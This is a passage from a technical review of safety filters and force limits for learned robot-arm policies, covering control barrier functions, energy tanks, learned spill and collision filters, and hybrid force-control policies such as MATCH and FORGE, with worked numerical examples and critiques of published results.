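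Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that safety filters can keep contact forces within bounds by making small changes to a learned policy's commands, especially when the arm first touches something or a contact begins to slide. But many recent filters for robot arms restrict something other than force, such as speed, tilt or collisions, so they prevent excessive force only to the extent that it depends on what they restrict.

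### How a control barrier function works

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h, which converts the robot's state x into a single number. The state includes whatever the restriction depends on, such as positions, speeds or forces. A state is safe if h(x) ≥ 0, and the safe set contains all such states. For a force limit of 30 N, h could be 30 minus the contact force in newtons, which is 10 at a force of 20 N and negative above the limit.

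The filter also restricts how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly when h is large, but the permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, and h must not fall at all when it is zero. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition therefore stays in the set.

At each control step, the filter takes the policy's command, u_policy, and solves an optimisation problem:

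minimise ‖u − u_policy‖ over the available commands u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The solution is the nearest allowed command. If the policy's own command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose an obstacle blocks an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and the policy moves the target forward at 5 cm/s. The force then rises by 50 N per second. If α is 2 per second, the filter allows a rise of 2 × (30 − F) newtons per second, where F is the present force. The policy's command passes unchanged until the force reaches 5 N. At 20 N the filter slows the target to 2 cm/s, and at 29 N to 2 mm/s, so the force approaches 30 N without exceeding it. If a disturbance pushed the force up to 35 N, the condition would make the target retreat at 1 cm/s or faster. (This and the other worked examples in this section are illustrative.)

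This simple barrier works for sustained pressing but not for impacts. An arm moving freely exerts no contact force, so h stays at 30 until impact, and the force can spike before any new command takes effect. h is a valid control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition. To satisfy this requirement, h would have to include the arm's speed and its distance from the surface, so the filter would need the surface's location.

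### Switching to a backup policy

A simpler kind of filter lets the policy act freely until its next command would take the robot out of the safe set, then gives control to a backup policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, call this "least-restrictive" filtering. With the blocked arm, this filter would let the target advance at the full 5 cm/s until the force was about to pass 30 N. The backup policy might then withdraw the arm. Once the force was safely below the limit, the original policy would regain control and could start pressing again. A barrier filter intervenes earlier but usually changes each command less.

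The smallest change to a command is not always the best one, because the optimisation measures only the distance between commands, not their effect on the task. Suppose a policy tries to correct a plug by moving it 2 mm forward and 2 mm sideways while its tip rests on the socket. If the forward motion would exceed the force limit, the nearest allowed command may drop the forward part and keep the sideways part. As in the earlier example, moving 2 mm sideways with the tip stuck tilts the plug by nearly 4 degrees. Scaling both parts down together would reduce the tilt, and a backup policy that first lifted the plug clear would avoid it.

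### A kinetic-energy limit for handovers

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. Contact with the hand is hard to avoid in this task, so they aimed to keep the force below 50 N, which they took as the threshold of discomfort.

The policy learned in simulation by reinforcement learning. When the team rewarded it only for reaching the hand, it exceeded 50 N in 52 percent of episodes. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13 percent, and adding terms that discouraged abrupt changes in step size and large steps near the hand reduced it to 0.2 percent. Over 1,000 test episodes, the final policy succeeded 87 percent of the time. Of two standard constrained reinforcement learning methods, one succeeded 33 percent of the time with a violation rate of 2.4 percent, and the other succeeded 56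 percent of the time with a violation rate of 0.2 percent.

Random variation in the policy's actions could still produce commands that were too fast, so the team added a filter for the real arm. Its barrier function is:

h = 0.30 J − ½mv²

Here v is the speed of the robot's hand, and m is a mass of 0.93 kg. The team chose the budget of 0.30 J empirically. With this barrier function, the optimisation reduces to a speed limit. If the commanded speed is above 0.80 m/s, the filter scales it down to 0.80 m/s without changing its direction, and otherwise it leaves the command alone.

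Twelve participants took part in 360 handovers, repeating each combination of five objects and two hand positions three times. The peak force stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95 percent of them. Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy limit guarantees a contact force below 50 N and does not depend on the hand's properties or the object's shape.

These handovers are good evidence that the whole system was gentle, but they are weak evidence for the guarantee. For a given contact stiffness, a fifth of the force corresponds to a twenty-fifth of the energy, so the arm was probably moving far below its speed limit when it touched the hand. The learned policy's slow approach alone could explain the low forces. All 360 trials used the filter, and the simulated comparison of runs with and without it covers energy and speed but not force. Participants also acted cautiously, as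 instructed, and sometimes moved their hands slightly to help the robot finish.

### From kinetic energy to contact force

The claim can be checked with a simple model of an impact. Suppose the arm hits an immovable, elastic surface of stiffness k, and all its kinetic energy E goes into compressing the surface. The peak force is:

F = √(2Ek)

With an energy budget of 0.30 J, the peak force reaches 50 N at a contact stiffness of about 4,200 N/m. It stays below 50 N for softer contacts but rises to 173 N at 50,000 N/m. Limiting the peak to 50 N at that higher stiffness would require a budget of 0.025 J, which corresponds to a speed of 23 cm/s. The barrier function does not include contact stiffness, so a fixed budget of 0.30 J cannot guarantee that the force stays within 50 N for every contact.

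A hand that can move away receives a smaller peak force. If it has a mass of 0.5 kg, the value used in the simulation, only about 0.10 J goes into compression, and the peak force at a stiffness of 50,000 N/m is about 102 N. If the hand rests on a table, it cannot move away, so the higher figure applies.

The arm can also exceed the energy budget if the filter assumes too low a mass. If the effective mass were 3 kg, as in the earlier impact example, the arm would carry 0.97 J at 0.80 m/s, more than three times the budget. The filter would still allow this speed because it would calculate the energy with a mass of 0.93 kg.

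Like other speed limits, the filter does not respond when the arm keeps pressing on something, because a stationary arm has no kinetic energy. The arm in this study is position-controlled, and the filter would let the target position keep moving deeper into the hand or the table at any speed below the cap.

The real arm was also less accurate than the simulated one, and only half of its 30 test reaches ended within 1 cm of the goal. Mulkana and colleagues attribute some of the error to the filter, which they say suppresses corrective motions near the target. But the filter's speed cap of 0.80 m/s should not affect slow corrections, so differences between the simulation and the real arm may explain more of the error.

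### Energy tanks

An energy tank limits the energy that the controller may spend over time. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, used one with policies that push boxes and slide a tool through a maze by touch. At each control step, the tank calculates the mechanical power p, which is the commanded force times the arm's speed in the direction of the force, taken as a positive number. It then scales the command by a factor γ:

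γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(pΔt))

Here P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank, and Δt is the length of the control step. After each step, the tank loses γpΔt of energy. The full version also counts rotation and can refill the tank. An arm that pushes with 20 N at 5 cm/s uses 1 W, so a 0.30 J tank would run out after 0.3 seconds, or 15 mm of movement.

This method counts the work the arm does while it moves. If the arm presses on a wall with 100 N and nothing moves, p is zero and the tank loses no energy. The controller's virtual spring stores more energy as the target advances past the blocked arm, but the method does not count this energy either, because it uses the arm's speed instead of the target's. Huang and colleagues define the robot's stored energy as kinetic plus potential when they introduce the idea, but their rule for draining the tank has no term for the spring.

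A budget that did cover the spring would limit sustained force. At a controller stiffness K, a stored energy E corresponds to a force of √(2EK), so a budget of 0.30 J at 1,000 N/m would limit the sustained force to about 24 N. This formula is easier to use than the similar one for impacts because the engineer sets the controller's stiffness but does not know the stiffness of whatever the arm might hit. The budget would also limit the energy that the spring releases when a stuck part comes free.

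Huang and colleagues used the same tank with two policies in a real maze with corridors 5 to 6 cm wide. One policy planned whole, smooth paths and succeeded in 89 percent of trials, while the other chose each step separately and succeeded in 60 percent. The 95th percentile of the force was 8.5 N for the smooth policy and 11.2 N for the step-by-step policy. The tank intervened often with the step-by-step policy and made its motion hesitant. Huang and colleagues did not test either policy in the maze without the tank, so the results show the effect of smoother planning, not how much the tank reduced the force.

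The energy tank in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) supplies the energy for changing the arm's stiffness, including the energy added by stiffening an arm that is already pressing. The policy learns under two constraints, one on the energy left in the tank and one on how fast it drains. The paper cautions that a learned model does not always predict the risk correctly.

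### Learning a barrier from images of spills

Some failures are hard to express as a formula. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot to pick up an open bag of small round sweets without spilling any, using camera images and its hand position. They started with recorded images labelled by whether they showed a spill. A neural network called a world model learned to predict how a compressed version of the images would change after each action. Reinforcement learning inside this model then estimated how close each action would bring the robot to a spill if it acted as safely as possible afterwards. They used this estimate as the barrier function.

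Earlier versions of the method used a switching filter, and their estimates were poorly suited to finding the nearest safe action. The score was high and nearly the same for all safe states, then dropped abruptly at the spill, so it barely indicated which actions brought a spill closer. Nakamura and colleagues penalised abrupt changes during training so that the score would fall gradually. They also trained the estimate on actions from both the task policy and the backup policy, because the filter has to evaluate both. The filter can score about 7,600 possible actions in 10 milliseconds, and it chooses the one closest to the task policy's action among those that meet the barrier condition.

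The team tested the filters on a diffusion policy trained on 215 demonstrations, which deliberately included grasps likely to cause a spill. They ran 20 trials with each filter from each of three starting positions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot spilled the sweets, stalled without lifting the bag, or lifted it safely, in that order.

| Policy's behaviour from this start | No filter | Switching filter | Smooth filter |
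|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently unsafe | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Consistently safe | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Mixed | 85 / 0 / 15 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 60 / 40 |
| Average | 62 / 0 / 38 | 0 / 62 / 38 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

The switching filter prevented every spill but did not help the robot lift more bags, because the robot stalled. The smooth filter also prevented every spill and more than doubled the success rate. No spills occurred in 60 trials, but the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. A version of the smooth filter trained without the penalty on abrupt changes performed the same on average as the switching filter, so the gain depended on a well-shaped barrier function.

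In a separate test, the team commanded a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets. The smooth filter removed the unsafe part of the motion, so the bag slid along the table instead. Dropping part of a command worked well here, but it could tilt a plug in another task.

The smooth filter still stalled in 60 percent of trials from the mixed start. It sometimes moved the arm into positions unlike those in the demonstrations, and the policy could not finish the task from there. A filter can therefore cause the out-of-distribution situations that lead to unplanned corrective motions.

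The spill filter does not measure or limit force. The gripper could press the bag hard into the table without spilling anything, and the images might look normal. Training the filter on labelled images of crushed objects would teach it to recognise damage, but images from just before the damage may not show how hard the gripper is pressing.

### Tilting bottles and avoiding collisions

In clutter, a filter can either try to prevent all contact or allow contact and restrict its consequences. *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach, letting a simulated arm push bottles aside on a table as long as none tilted beyond 15 degrees.

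The filter needs the position and tilt of each bottle over the last few time steps. A neural network estimates a barrier value for each bottle from these and the hand's next position, and the filter uses the lowest value. A bottle's recent movement gives indirect evidence of its mass, its friction and any neighbours pressing on it. Because the network handles one bottle at a time, the team could train it with four bottles and test it with up to 40.

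The first version of the filter was so cautious that the arm froze in dense scenes, so the team retrained it on situations close to the boundary of the safe set. They then ran 100 trials each with 4, 10, 20 and 40 bottles. The version with the larger safety margin caused no violations with 4 or 10 bottles. In the failed trials, the largest tilt averaged about 18 degrees with 20 bottles and 19 degrees with 40, compared with 68 and 46 degrees without the filter.

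Tilt is not a reliable measure of contact force. The simulated bottles were 20 cm tall with a radius of 5 cm, so a 1.3 kg bottle starts to tip when the hand pushes the top with about 3 N. A push near the base makes it slide instead. If the bottle then meets a wall, it can stay upright while the force grows with the position error, as with the jammed jar in the cabinet, and the filter would not intervene.

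*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter meant to prevent collisions. The filter needs the position and dimensions of every object to build a virtual copy of the scene. It tests about 1,000 joint positions around the arm's current pose, cuts away regions where it finds collisions, and repeats this on what remains. If a statistical test gives high confidence that collisions occupy no more than 2 percent of the final region, the filter shortens the policy's movement to stay inside that region, without changing the direction of the joint motion. The test applies only to the virtual scene, so the filter offers no protection against collisions with objects missing from the copy.

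In 200 simulated episodes of picking a can out of clutter, a diffusion policy was in collision for 31.3 percent of the time steps. The filter reduced this to 0.04 percent, but the success rate fell from 73 to 66 percent. An earlier filter, RAIL, also prevented most collisions but reduced success to 53 percent.

The team then placed an unfamiliar obstacle in the usual path of a real arm. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs, with contact ranging from a light touch to knocking it over, but still completed the task in 52 percent of them. With the filter, the arm never hit the obstacle and completed the task in 44 percent of runs.

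Neither of these filters measures force. Banning contact prevents the force of a collision, but it also blocks the gentle pushes that a robot needs in a packed cabinet. The bottle filter allows those pushes but doesn't limit their force.

### Restricting the contact force itself

A barrier function can limit the predicted contact force, as in the 30 N example, but this force changes abruptly when contact begins. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, 2026) uses a model that smooths the change so that a filter can calculate how a command will affect the force.

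The smoothing also introduces errors into the predicted force. Less smoothing can make the prediction more accurate near a given state, but the team found that it did not steadily reduce violations of the force limit. A standard barrier filter let the force exceed the limit because the model underpredicted it. The team used simulated runs near the limit to choose the amount of smoothing, then tightened the barrier condition by a fixed margin. This eliminated the violations in simulations of four contact-rich systems.

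*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) uses barrier functions to keep the force at each fingertip of a robot hand between a minimum, so that the finger does not lose contact, and a maximum, so that it does not press too hard. An optimisation with several constraints may have no solution. This filter avoids this problem because it can reduce the force used to manipulate the object to zero, although the hand may then make no progress.

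Combining a barrier function with a compliant controller does not necessarily limit force. Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026) combined a barrier function with impedance control in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, but their barrier covers joint positions and speeds. In simulation, the controller kept a seven-joint arm within those limits despite external forces and large errors in the model of the arm. An arm can meet both limits while pressing hard on an object within its permitted range.

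### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter's model can be out of distribution, just as a policy can. Suppose a filter with a 30 N limit was trained on soft objects with a stiffness of about 2,000 N/m, and a stiffly controlled arm presses with 20 N on a harder object with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m. The filter predicts that another millimetre of motion will add 2 N and allows it, but the force rises to 40 N. A 5 N safety margin would not have stopped the motion, because the predicted 22 N is still below the reduced limit of 25 N.

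*Learning to Nudge* states that the margin must be at least as large as the effect of the model's worst error on the barrier value. Engineers can estimate that error only for the kinds of scene they have data on, and all the bottles in the study had the same height and radius. A taller bottle would tip more easily, but the filter's inputs would not show that it was taller.

A physics simulator can test a policy's plan against many possible objects. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* for an ACT policy that passes a box from one arm to another. They simulated the whole task with a best guess of the box's mass and friction, picked out two risky moments, and recalculated both for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.

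Each calculation gives a score that approaches 1 as the box nears slipping or a motor nears its maximum torque. The filter averages the scores, weighted by how likely each combination of mass and friction is, and rejects the plan if the average is above 0.75 at either moment. The motor score was 0.78 at first, so the filter rejected the plan. The team then narrowed the range of masses and frictions, as if the robot had measured the box, and the highest score fell to 0.37.

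This method relies on the first simulation to choose which moments to check. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that if the real box differs greatly from the best guess, its motion may differ too, making the check less relevant. Averaging can also hide an unlikely but serious failure. A 10 percent chance of a score of 1 and a 90 percent chance of 0.3 give an average of 0.37, which passes. The slip score also falls as the gripper squeezes harder, because a tighter grip reduces the risk of slipping. The filter could therefore approve a grip that crushes the box, as long as the motors stay well below their torque limits.

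A learned filter and a learned policy may also fail together. In the bag task, both used images from the same cameras, and the world model's training data included runs of the policy. An unusual bag or reflection could mislead both, so the filter might approve a bad correction. A limit based on measured force or the controller's stiffness is less prone to this problem because it does not depend on recognising the scene.

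### Retrying against a filter

A policy that chooses its actions only from recent images tends to repeat a command while the scene looks the same. If a filter blocks the command, the scene stays unchanged, so the policy outputs the same command again and the filter blocks it again.

Beaudin and colleagues saw two versions of this problem. Their filter normally moves the arm toward the centre of the safe region when it cannot verify a command. When they made it stop the arm instead, success in the simulated can task fell from 66 to 44 percent because the arm got stuck close to obstacles. Moving away avoided many of these stalls, but on the real arm, the policy sometimes moved the arm toward the obstacle and the filter moved it back, repeatedly, until the run failed. Even successful runs with the obstacle took 97 seconds on average, compared with 54 seconds without the filter.

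A stall can cause damage when the arm is in contact with something, while in free space it mostly wastes time. In the first example of this section, the blocked arm's contact force settles just below 30 N and stays there for as long as the policy commands forward motion. Ten seconds at that force gives an impulse of nearly 300 N·s, about 14 times the net impulse limit in the cabinet study. The barrier condition holds throughout because it limits the force but not its duration.

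Energy tanks have a similar weakness if they refill between attempts. Ten attempts at 0.30 J each can put 3 J into a part, although no single attempt exceeds the budget.

Training the policy with the filter in place could reduce stalling, as Beaudin and colleagues suggest, because the policy would learn what happens after an intervention. The system could also count consecutive interventions and withdraw the arm after a set number, much like the fixed lift in the wrench study.

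## Policies that choose force or are given a force limit

The limits and filters described so far act on a policy's commands after it outputs them. A policy can also control force itself, either by outputting a force instead of a position or by taking a maximum force as an input and learning to stay below it.

### Choosing position or force along each direction

Hybrid position-force control, which Raibert and Craig described in 1981, tracks a position along some directions and a force along the others. A robot that is feeling for a hole with the tip of a peg can hold a downward force of 5 N while it sets the peg's sideways position. If the surface is 20 mm higher than expected, the peg comes to rest 20 mm higher and still presses with 5 N. Under impedance control at 1,000 N/m, the same difference in height would add 20 N. (This and the other worked examples in this section are illustrative.)

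Engineers traditionally decide in advance which directions get which kind of control. Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, instead trained a policy that makes this choice 15 times per second while it inserts a fragile peg. Their training method is Mode-Aware Training for Contact Handling (MATCH). For each of the three directions, the policy outputs a target position, a target force and the probability of using position control. The controller then applies one of two rules:

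position control: a = k_p(x_target − x) − k_d v

force control: a = k_f(f_target − f)

Here, a is the acceleration the controller commands, x and v are the arm's position and velocity, f is the measured force, and k_p, k_d and k_f are fixed gains.

The policy learns in simulation by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable if they led to high rewards. A plain version, Hybrid-Basic, treats every output as part of the action, including the target force along a direction where the controller used position control. Training then adjusts numbers that had no effect on the robot. MATCH leaves the unused target out. If p is the probability of choosing position control, the probability of the action along one direction is:

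p × P(target position), if the policy chose position control

(1 − p) × P(target force), if it chose force control

With this change, the hybrid policy learned about as quickly as a policy that only commands positions, while Hybrid-Basic needed more practice.

Early in training the arm is mostly in free space, where force control makes it accelerate, so the policy tends to abandon force control before learning when it is useful. Brown and colleagues therefore added a training term that uses the simulator's exact record of contacts to reward force control along directions in contact and position control along the others. Without this term, the probability of choosing force control fell below 0.1 percent and MATCH's success rate dropped from 97 to 82 percent.

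The trained policy used force control in 84 percent of time steps in contact and 2.9 percent of those in free space. It mostly controlled the downward force while searching for the hole, then returned to position control as the peg went in. Engineers have designed similar strategies by hand.

### Broken pegs and average force

In the simulated tests, a force above 10 N broke the peg. The hole was 8 mm wide with a clearance of about 0.5 mm. The team trained each kind of policy five times and ran 100 attempts with each trained policy. One of the alternatives was VICES, a variable impedance policy that sets the arm's stiffness as well as its target.

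| Policy | Success (%) | Broken pegs (%) | Average force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 95.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Variable impedance (VICES) | 95.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Hybrid-Basic | 98.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| MATCH | 97.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

MATCH broke none of its 500 pegs, but the position-only policies broke only eight. Breakage rates varied so much between training runs that one poor run could account for most of those eight.

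The hybrid policies pressed harder on average yet broke fewer pegs, because breakage depends on the peak force. Brown and colleagues saw the position-only policies repeatedly lose and regain contact, while the hybrid policies kept a steady pressure on the rim and slid the tip around until it reached the hole. When the team increased the error in the hole's estimated position to as much as 7.5 mm, the hybrid policies broke pegs less than half as often as the position-only ones. The hybrid policies did no better than VICES in success or breakage.

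The team then tested the most successful policy of each kind on a real Franka Research 3, with a breaking threshold of 20 N. With errors of up to 7.5 mm, MATCH succeeded in 68 percent of trials and the position-only policy in 33 percent. MATCH and VICES had similar success rates, but MATCH applied up to about 30 percent less force on average.

That reduction is encouraging, but average force predicted breakage poorly in simulation. Brown and colleagues also report much higher maximum forces for VICES, which would matter more than average force, but the plot they cite shows energy use. Only one peg broke in the real trials, under the position-only policy, which is too little data to rank the methods by breakage.

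### A force limit as an input

Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, kept position targets but gave the policy a force threshold as an input. The policy learned in simulation to insert a peg, mesh gears or thread a nut while the fixed part's position was uncertain by a few millimetres. It also received the measured contact force F. Whenever F exceeded the threshold F_th during training, the reward fell by:

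β × max(0, F − F_th)

The weight β was 0.2 for the peg and 0.05 for the gear and nut. The team varied the threshold between 5 and 10 N during training so an operator could later choose a value without retraining the policy.

This penalty discourages excess force but does not forbid it. In the peg task, exceeding the threshold by 5 N for one time step deducts 1 point, as much as the bonus for a successful insertion adds. A policy can therefore score higher by briefly pressing too hard if that makes the peg go in. On the real robot there is no penalty and nothing checks the force against the threshold, so the policy respects the threshold only as far as it learned to in training. The only enforced limit is in the controller, which clips the distance between the target and the arm, as SERL does. This clipping caps the spring force, and the team varied the cap between 6.4 and 20 N during training.

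FORGE tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 45 trials for each method and task. The table compares FORGE with two kinds of policy trained without force readings or a force penalty: a simplified version of FORGE, and IndustReal, an earlier method for training assembly policies in simulation. Each cell gives the success rate, average force and average peak force.

| Task | FORGE | Simplified version | IndustReal |
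|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm peg | 84%, 5.5 N, 12.8 N | 64%, 11.8 N, 17.9 N | 82%, 9.5 N, 21.2 N |
| Gear | 98%, 8.0 N, 15.1 N | 69%, 11.7 N, 18.3 N | 87%, 9.8 N, 20.5 N |
| M16 nut | 69%, 7.8 N, 14.5 N | 40%, 10.5 N, 17.3 N | 36%, 12.6 N, 22.3 N |

FORGE was the gentlest method on every task, but its peak forces exceeded 10 N, the highest threshold used in training. Noseworthy and colleagues describe the policies as respecting the threshold across a range of controller gains, but that test used a 7.5 N threshold and reported the average force in each trial, not the peak. As the team doubled the controller's stiffness, the average stayed low when the policy received force readings and rose when it didn't. The policy with force readings therefore learned to compensate for a stiffer arm, but a user would be wrong to treat 7.5 N as a maximum.

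### Raising the limit until the task succeeds

For parts that need a firm push, an operator can set the threshold above the insertion force listed on the data sheet. When that force is unknown, FORGE can search for it. The policy also learns to predict whether the task has succeeded, and if an attempt times out without a predicted success, the program raises the threshold and tries again.

Noseworthy and colleagues tested a force threshold that rose after each failed attempt on a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 N to close. The threshold started at 7.5 N and rose by 5 N each time. The buckle closed in all ten runs, nine times on the third attempt, at a threshold of 17.5 N. In the other run it closed at a threshold of 12.5 N, so the policy must have exceeded its limit. In two runs the policy did not detect that the buckle had closed.

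This procedure treats every time-out as a sign that the part needs more force. But an attempt also times out when a plug is jammed, and pushing harder along the same line doesn't free it, so the threshold would keep rising with each attempt. The buckle tests did not include this case because they began from nearly the same aligned position every time. When the team used a high threshold from the start and varied the starting position, success fell to six in ten because the buckle slipped in the gripper. The robot needed low force until the buckle was aligned and high force afterwards, and a single threshold can't provide both.

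### Position targets that stand for a force

A policy with position targets can also express an intended force by placing the target inside the object. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, made this explicit for a robot hand. An operator moved the robot's fingers by hand through a task while sensors at the base of the fingertips measured the contact force. The recorded fingertip position alone is useless as a command, because a finger resting on a hard surface is in the same place whether it presses lightly or firmly. The team therefore computed a new target:

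x_f = x_o + k_f f

Here x_o is the observed fingertip position, f is the force the finger exerted on the object, and k_f is a constant that converts newtons into distance. For an ideal spring, k_f would be 1 divided by the controller's stiffness, or about 0.0032 m/N at the team's stiffness of 310 N/m. The team tuned k_f by trial to 0.0045 m/N. The higher value may make up for friction and soft contact, which the formula leaves out.

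Policies trained on these targets succeeded in an average of 76 percent of trials across six tasks, including unscrewing a nut and opening an earphone case. Policies trained on the observed positions almost never succeeded. Usually the fingers reached the object but did not press on it.

As with the plug in the first section, an arm given the same target position presses harder if the object is nearer than it was in the demonstration. It also presses harder if the object is stiffer. Suppose an operator presses with 10 N on a sponge that has a stiffness of 500 N/m. The sponge compresses by 20 mm, and at an arm stiffness of 1,000 N/m the target lies another 10 mm further in, 30 mm below the original surface. If a rigid block of the same height replaces the sponge, the hand stops at the surface and the arm presses with 30 N. When a rigid object replaces a soft one in this way, the force grows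 by a factor of 1 + K/k, where K is the arm's stiffness and k is the stiffness of the object in the demonstration. The difference between the objects may be hard to see in the images.

DexForce, by Chen and colleagues, includes a related test with a box 100 g heavier and a nut screwed further onto its mount than in training. The scenes looked much like the demonstrations but required different forces, and the policies succeeded about half the time. The paper does not report whether the failures involved too much force or too little.

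### Commanding only forces

A policy that outputs force directly removes the need to convert force into distance. *Wrench-ACT* (Hechtl, Blei and colleagues, 2026) sets the controller's stiffness to zero and trains a version of ACT that outputs only a wrench (a force and a torque) and the gripper opening. The robot's force controller, running 500 times per second, then applies the wrench.

To collect demonstrations, the operator pushed on one arm while a second arm applied the same force to the task and passed its motion back to the first. The recorded actions were therefore the forces the operator meant to apply. For comparison, the team recorded ordinary demonstrations with a virtual-reality controller that commanded positions. They also converted the force actions into position actions and the position actions into force actions.

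Over five tasks with 50 trials each, the force policy succeeded in 76.8 percent of trials and the ordinary position policy in 40 percent. The advantage came from three insertion tasks. The difference was not statistically significant for clipping in a fuse or drawing a line with a pen. A force policy trained on forces calculated from the position demonstrations succeeded in 28.8 percent of trials, so changing the output without changing the demonstrations lowered the success rate.

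The pen task directly tests how the policies handle a moved object. Too much force pushes the pen through the cardboard box under the paper, and too little leaves no line. When the team raised the box by 2.5 cm, the force policy's success rate fell from 84 to 76 percent, while the ordinary position policy's fell from 78 to 24 percent, as the spring relation predicts.

A force command can still be out of date. On the connector task, success fell from 80 percent when the policy ran at 50 Hz to 36 percent at 30 Hz and 20 percent at 15 Hz. The controller held the commanded force throughout, but with fewer updates that force was more often wrong for the situation.

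### A fast force policy under a slow visual one

Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Force Policy*, divided control between two networks. A vision policy running at 5 Hz moves the arm through free space with position commands. During contact, a local policy running at 50 Hz uses force readings and a wrist camera to choose which directions to control by force and what force to apply.

The direction of the force matters as much as its size. When the robot scrapes a sticker off a table, friction tilts the measured force away from the vertical, so a policy that copies the measured direction pushes at an angle. The team corrected the demonstrations by separating the force against the surface from the friction along it. Training on the uncorrected direction reduced the success rate from 90 to 50 percent.

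On the hardest version of the sticker task, the full system succeeded in nine of ten trials, while no other method succeeded in more than two. It scored 65 percent at plugging in an electric-vehicle charger, with partial insertions counted as half a success, while the other methods scored at most 10 percent. The gaps are large, though the samples are small. Plugging in the charger takes about 160 N of force, close to the limit of the arm's motors, and small errors sometimes triggered the robot's hardware protection, which stopped the trial.

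The local force policy takes over only when it selects force control along at least one direction. Fang and colleagues explain that unintended contacts don't trigger this, so the vision policy keeps controlling the arm. Accidental touches therefore don't interrupt a movement, but the arm also stays under position control when it catches on something unexpected. This leaves the force policy inactive during the kind of contact that most often leads to an unplanned corrective motion.

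### When contact is lost

If a surface gives way under a position command whose target is 10 mm behind it, the arm moves about 10 mm and stops. A force command has no target position at which the arm would stop. In MATCH's rule for force control, the measured force f is zero in free space, so the controller commands a constant acceleration of k_f × f_target, and the arm gains speed until the force command ends. Brown and colleagues warn of this "unbounded acceleration". Chen and colleagues chose impedance control for DexForce partly because force control is prone to instability when contact comes and goes.

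Suppose a hand with an effective mass of 3 kg presses down with 5 N and slides off the edge of a box. Without damping, it accelerates at 1.7 m/s² and reaches 0.5 m/s after moving 7.5 cm in 0.3 seconds. If it then hits the hard surface from the earlier impact example, the peak force is about 270 N, more than 50 times the commanded 5 N. Even if the policy ran at 15 Hz and switched to position control at its next step, the hand would already have reached 0.11 m/s, enough for a peak force of about 60 N.

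Wrench-ACT subtracts a damping force proportional to the arm's velocity, so the speed in free space levels off at the commanded force divided by the damping. With the earlier damping of 77 N·s/m, a 5 N command produces at most 6.5 cm/s, but a 30 N command produces 39 cm/s and an impact of over 200 N. Hechtl and colleagues add that the gripper's mass of about 1 kg limits acceleration between policy steps, but this is reassuring only for small forces. If the gripper were the only mass to accelerate, an undamped 10 N command would add 20 cm/s in each 20-millisecond step. Hechtl and colleagues describe no separate cap on speed.

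A speed cap does little to limit sustained pressing under position control, but it works well with force control. There, the command already sets the sustained force, but speed still needs a limit because the arm can accelerate when it loses contact. The cap limits that speed without weakening a steady push.

Fang and colleagues' method avoids the problem by switching back to position control in free space, which works only if the local policy detects that contact has been lost. MATCH relies on similar detection, which is imperfect, since 2.9 percent of its free-space steps were under force control.

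### Learned limits in unfamiliar contacts

The main objection to all of these methods is that they regulate force with the same kind of network that made the original error. In an unfamiliar state, that network may choose position control when it should choose force control, or command the wrong force. Fang and colleagues saw something like this in RDP, a rival policy with a fast, learned response to force. When a box reached a wall while RDP was still pushing, the unfamiliar force readings led to erratic motions that turned the box the wrong way.

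MATCH offers some evidence to the contrary. It was trained with errors in the hole's position that had a standard deviation of 1 mm, yet in simulation its breakage rate stayed roughly constant as the errors grew to 7.5 mm. But even when the hole is further out of place, the tip of the peg still meets a flat rim, as it did in training. None of the studies measured peak forces when the hand or forearm struck an object that was absent from training, so it is unknown how well a learned limit holds in that situation.

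FORGE's tests support the argument for learned limits, that a fixed outer limit is too crude for delicate work. Without the force penalty, and with a softer controller that lowered the enforced limit, the peg policy had an average peak force of 11.9 N and succeeded in 64 percent of trials. With the penalty and a controller 1.5 times as stiff, the peak was 12.8 N and success rose to 84 percent. At that higher stiffness without the penalty, the peak was 16.6 N and success was 71 percent. Learning to moderate force therefore gave a combination of high success and low peak force that changing the stiffness alone did not.

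FORGE already combines the two kinds of limit. The range of forces in its stiffness test implies a clip distance of about 2 cm, so at the middle setting the spring force along one axis can't exceed about 12 N, even if the threshold has no effect on the policy. Impacts and diagonal pushes can go somewhat higher, as the 16.6 N peak shows. A policy that commands forces can have an equivalent bound on its output and a speed cap in case it loses contact.

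An outer limit has to allow the largest force that any part of the task needs, so the protection it gives varies widely between tasks. For FORGE's peg, the limit is only a few newtons above the learned threshold. For the vehicle charger, it would have to be above 160 N, so only the learned policy could keep the robot from pushing a misaligned plug with many times the force that cracked the plastic cup in the cabinet study.

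## Whether force restrictions can be written without knowing the task

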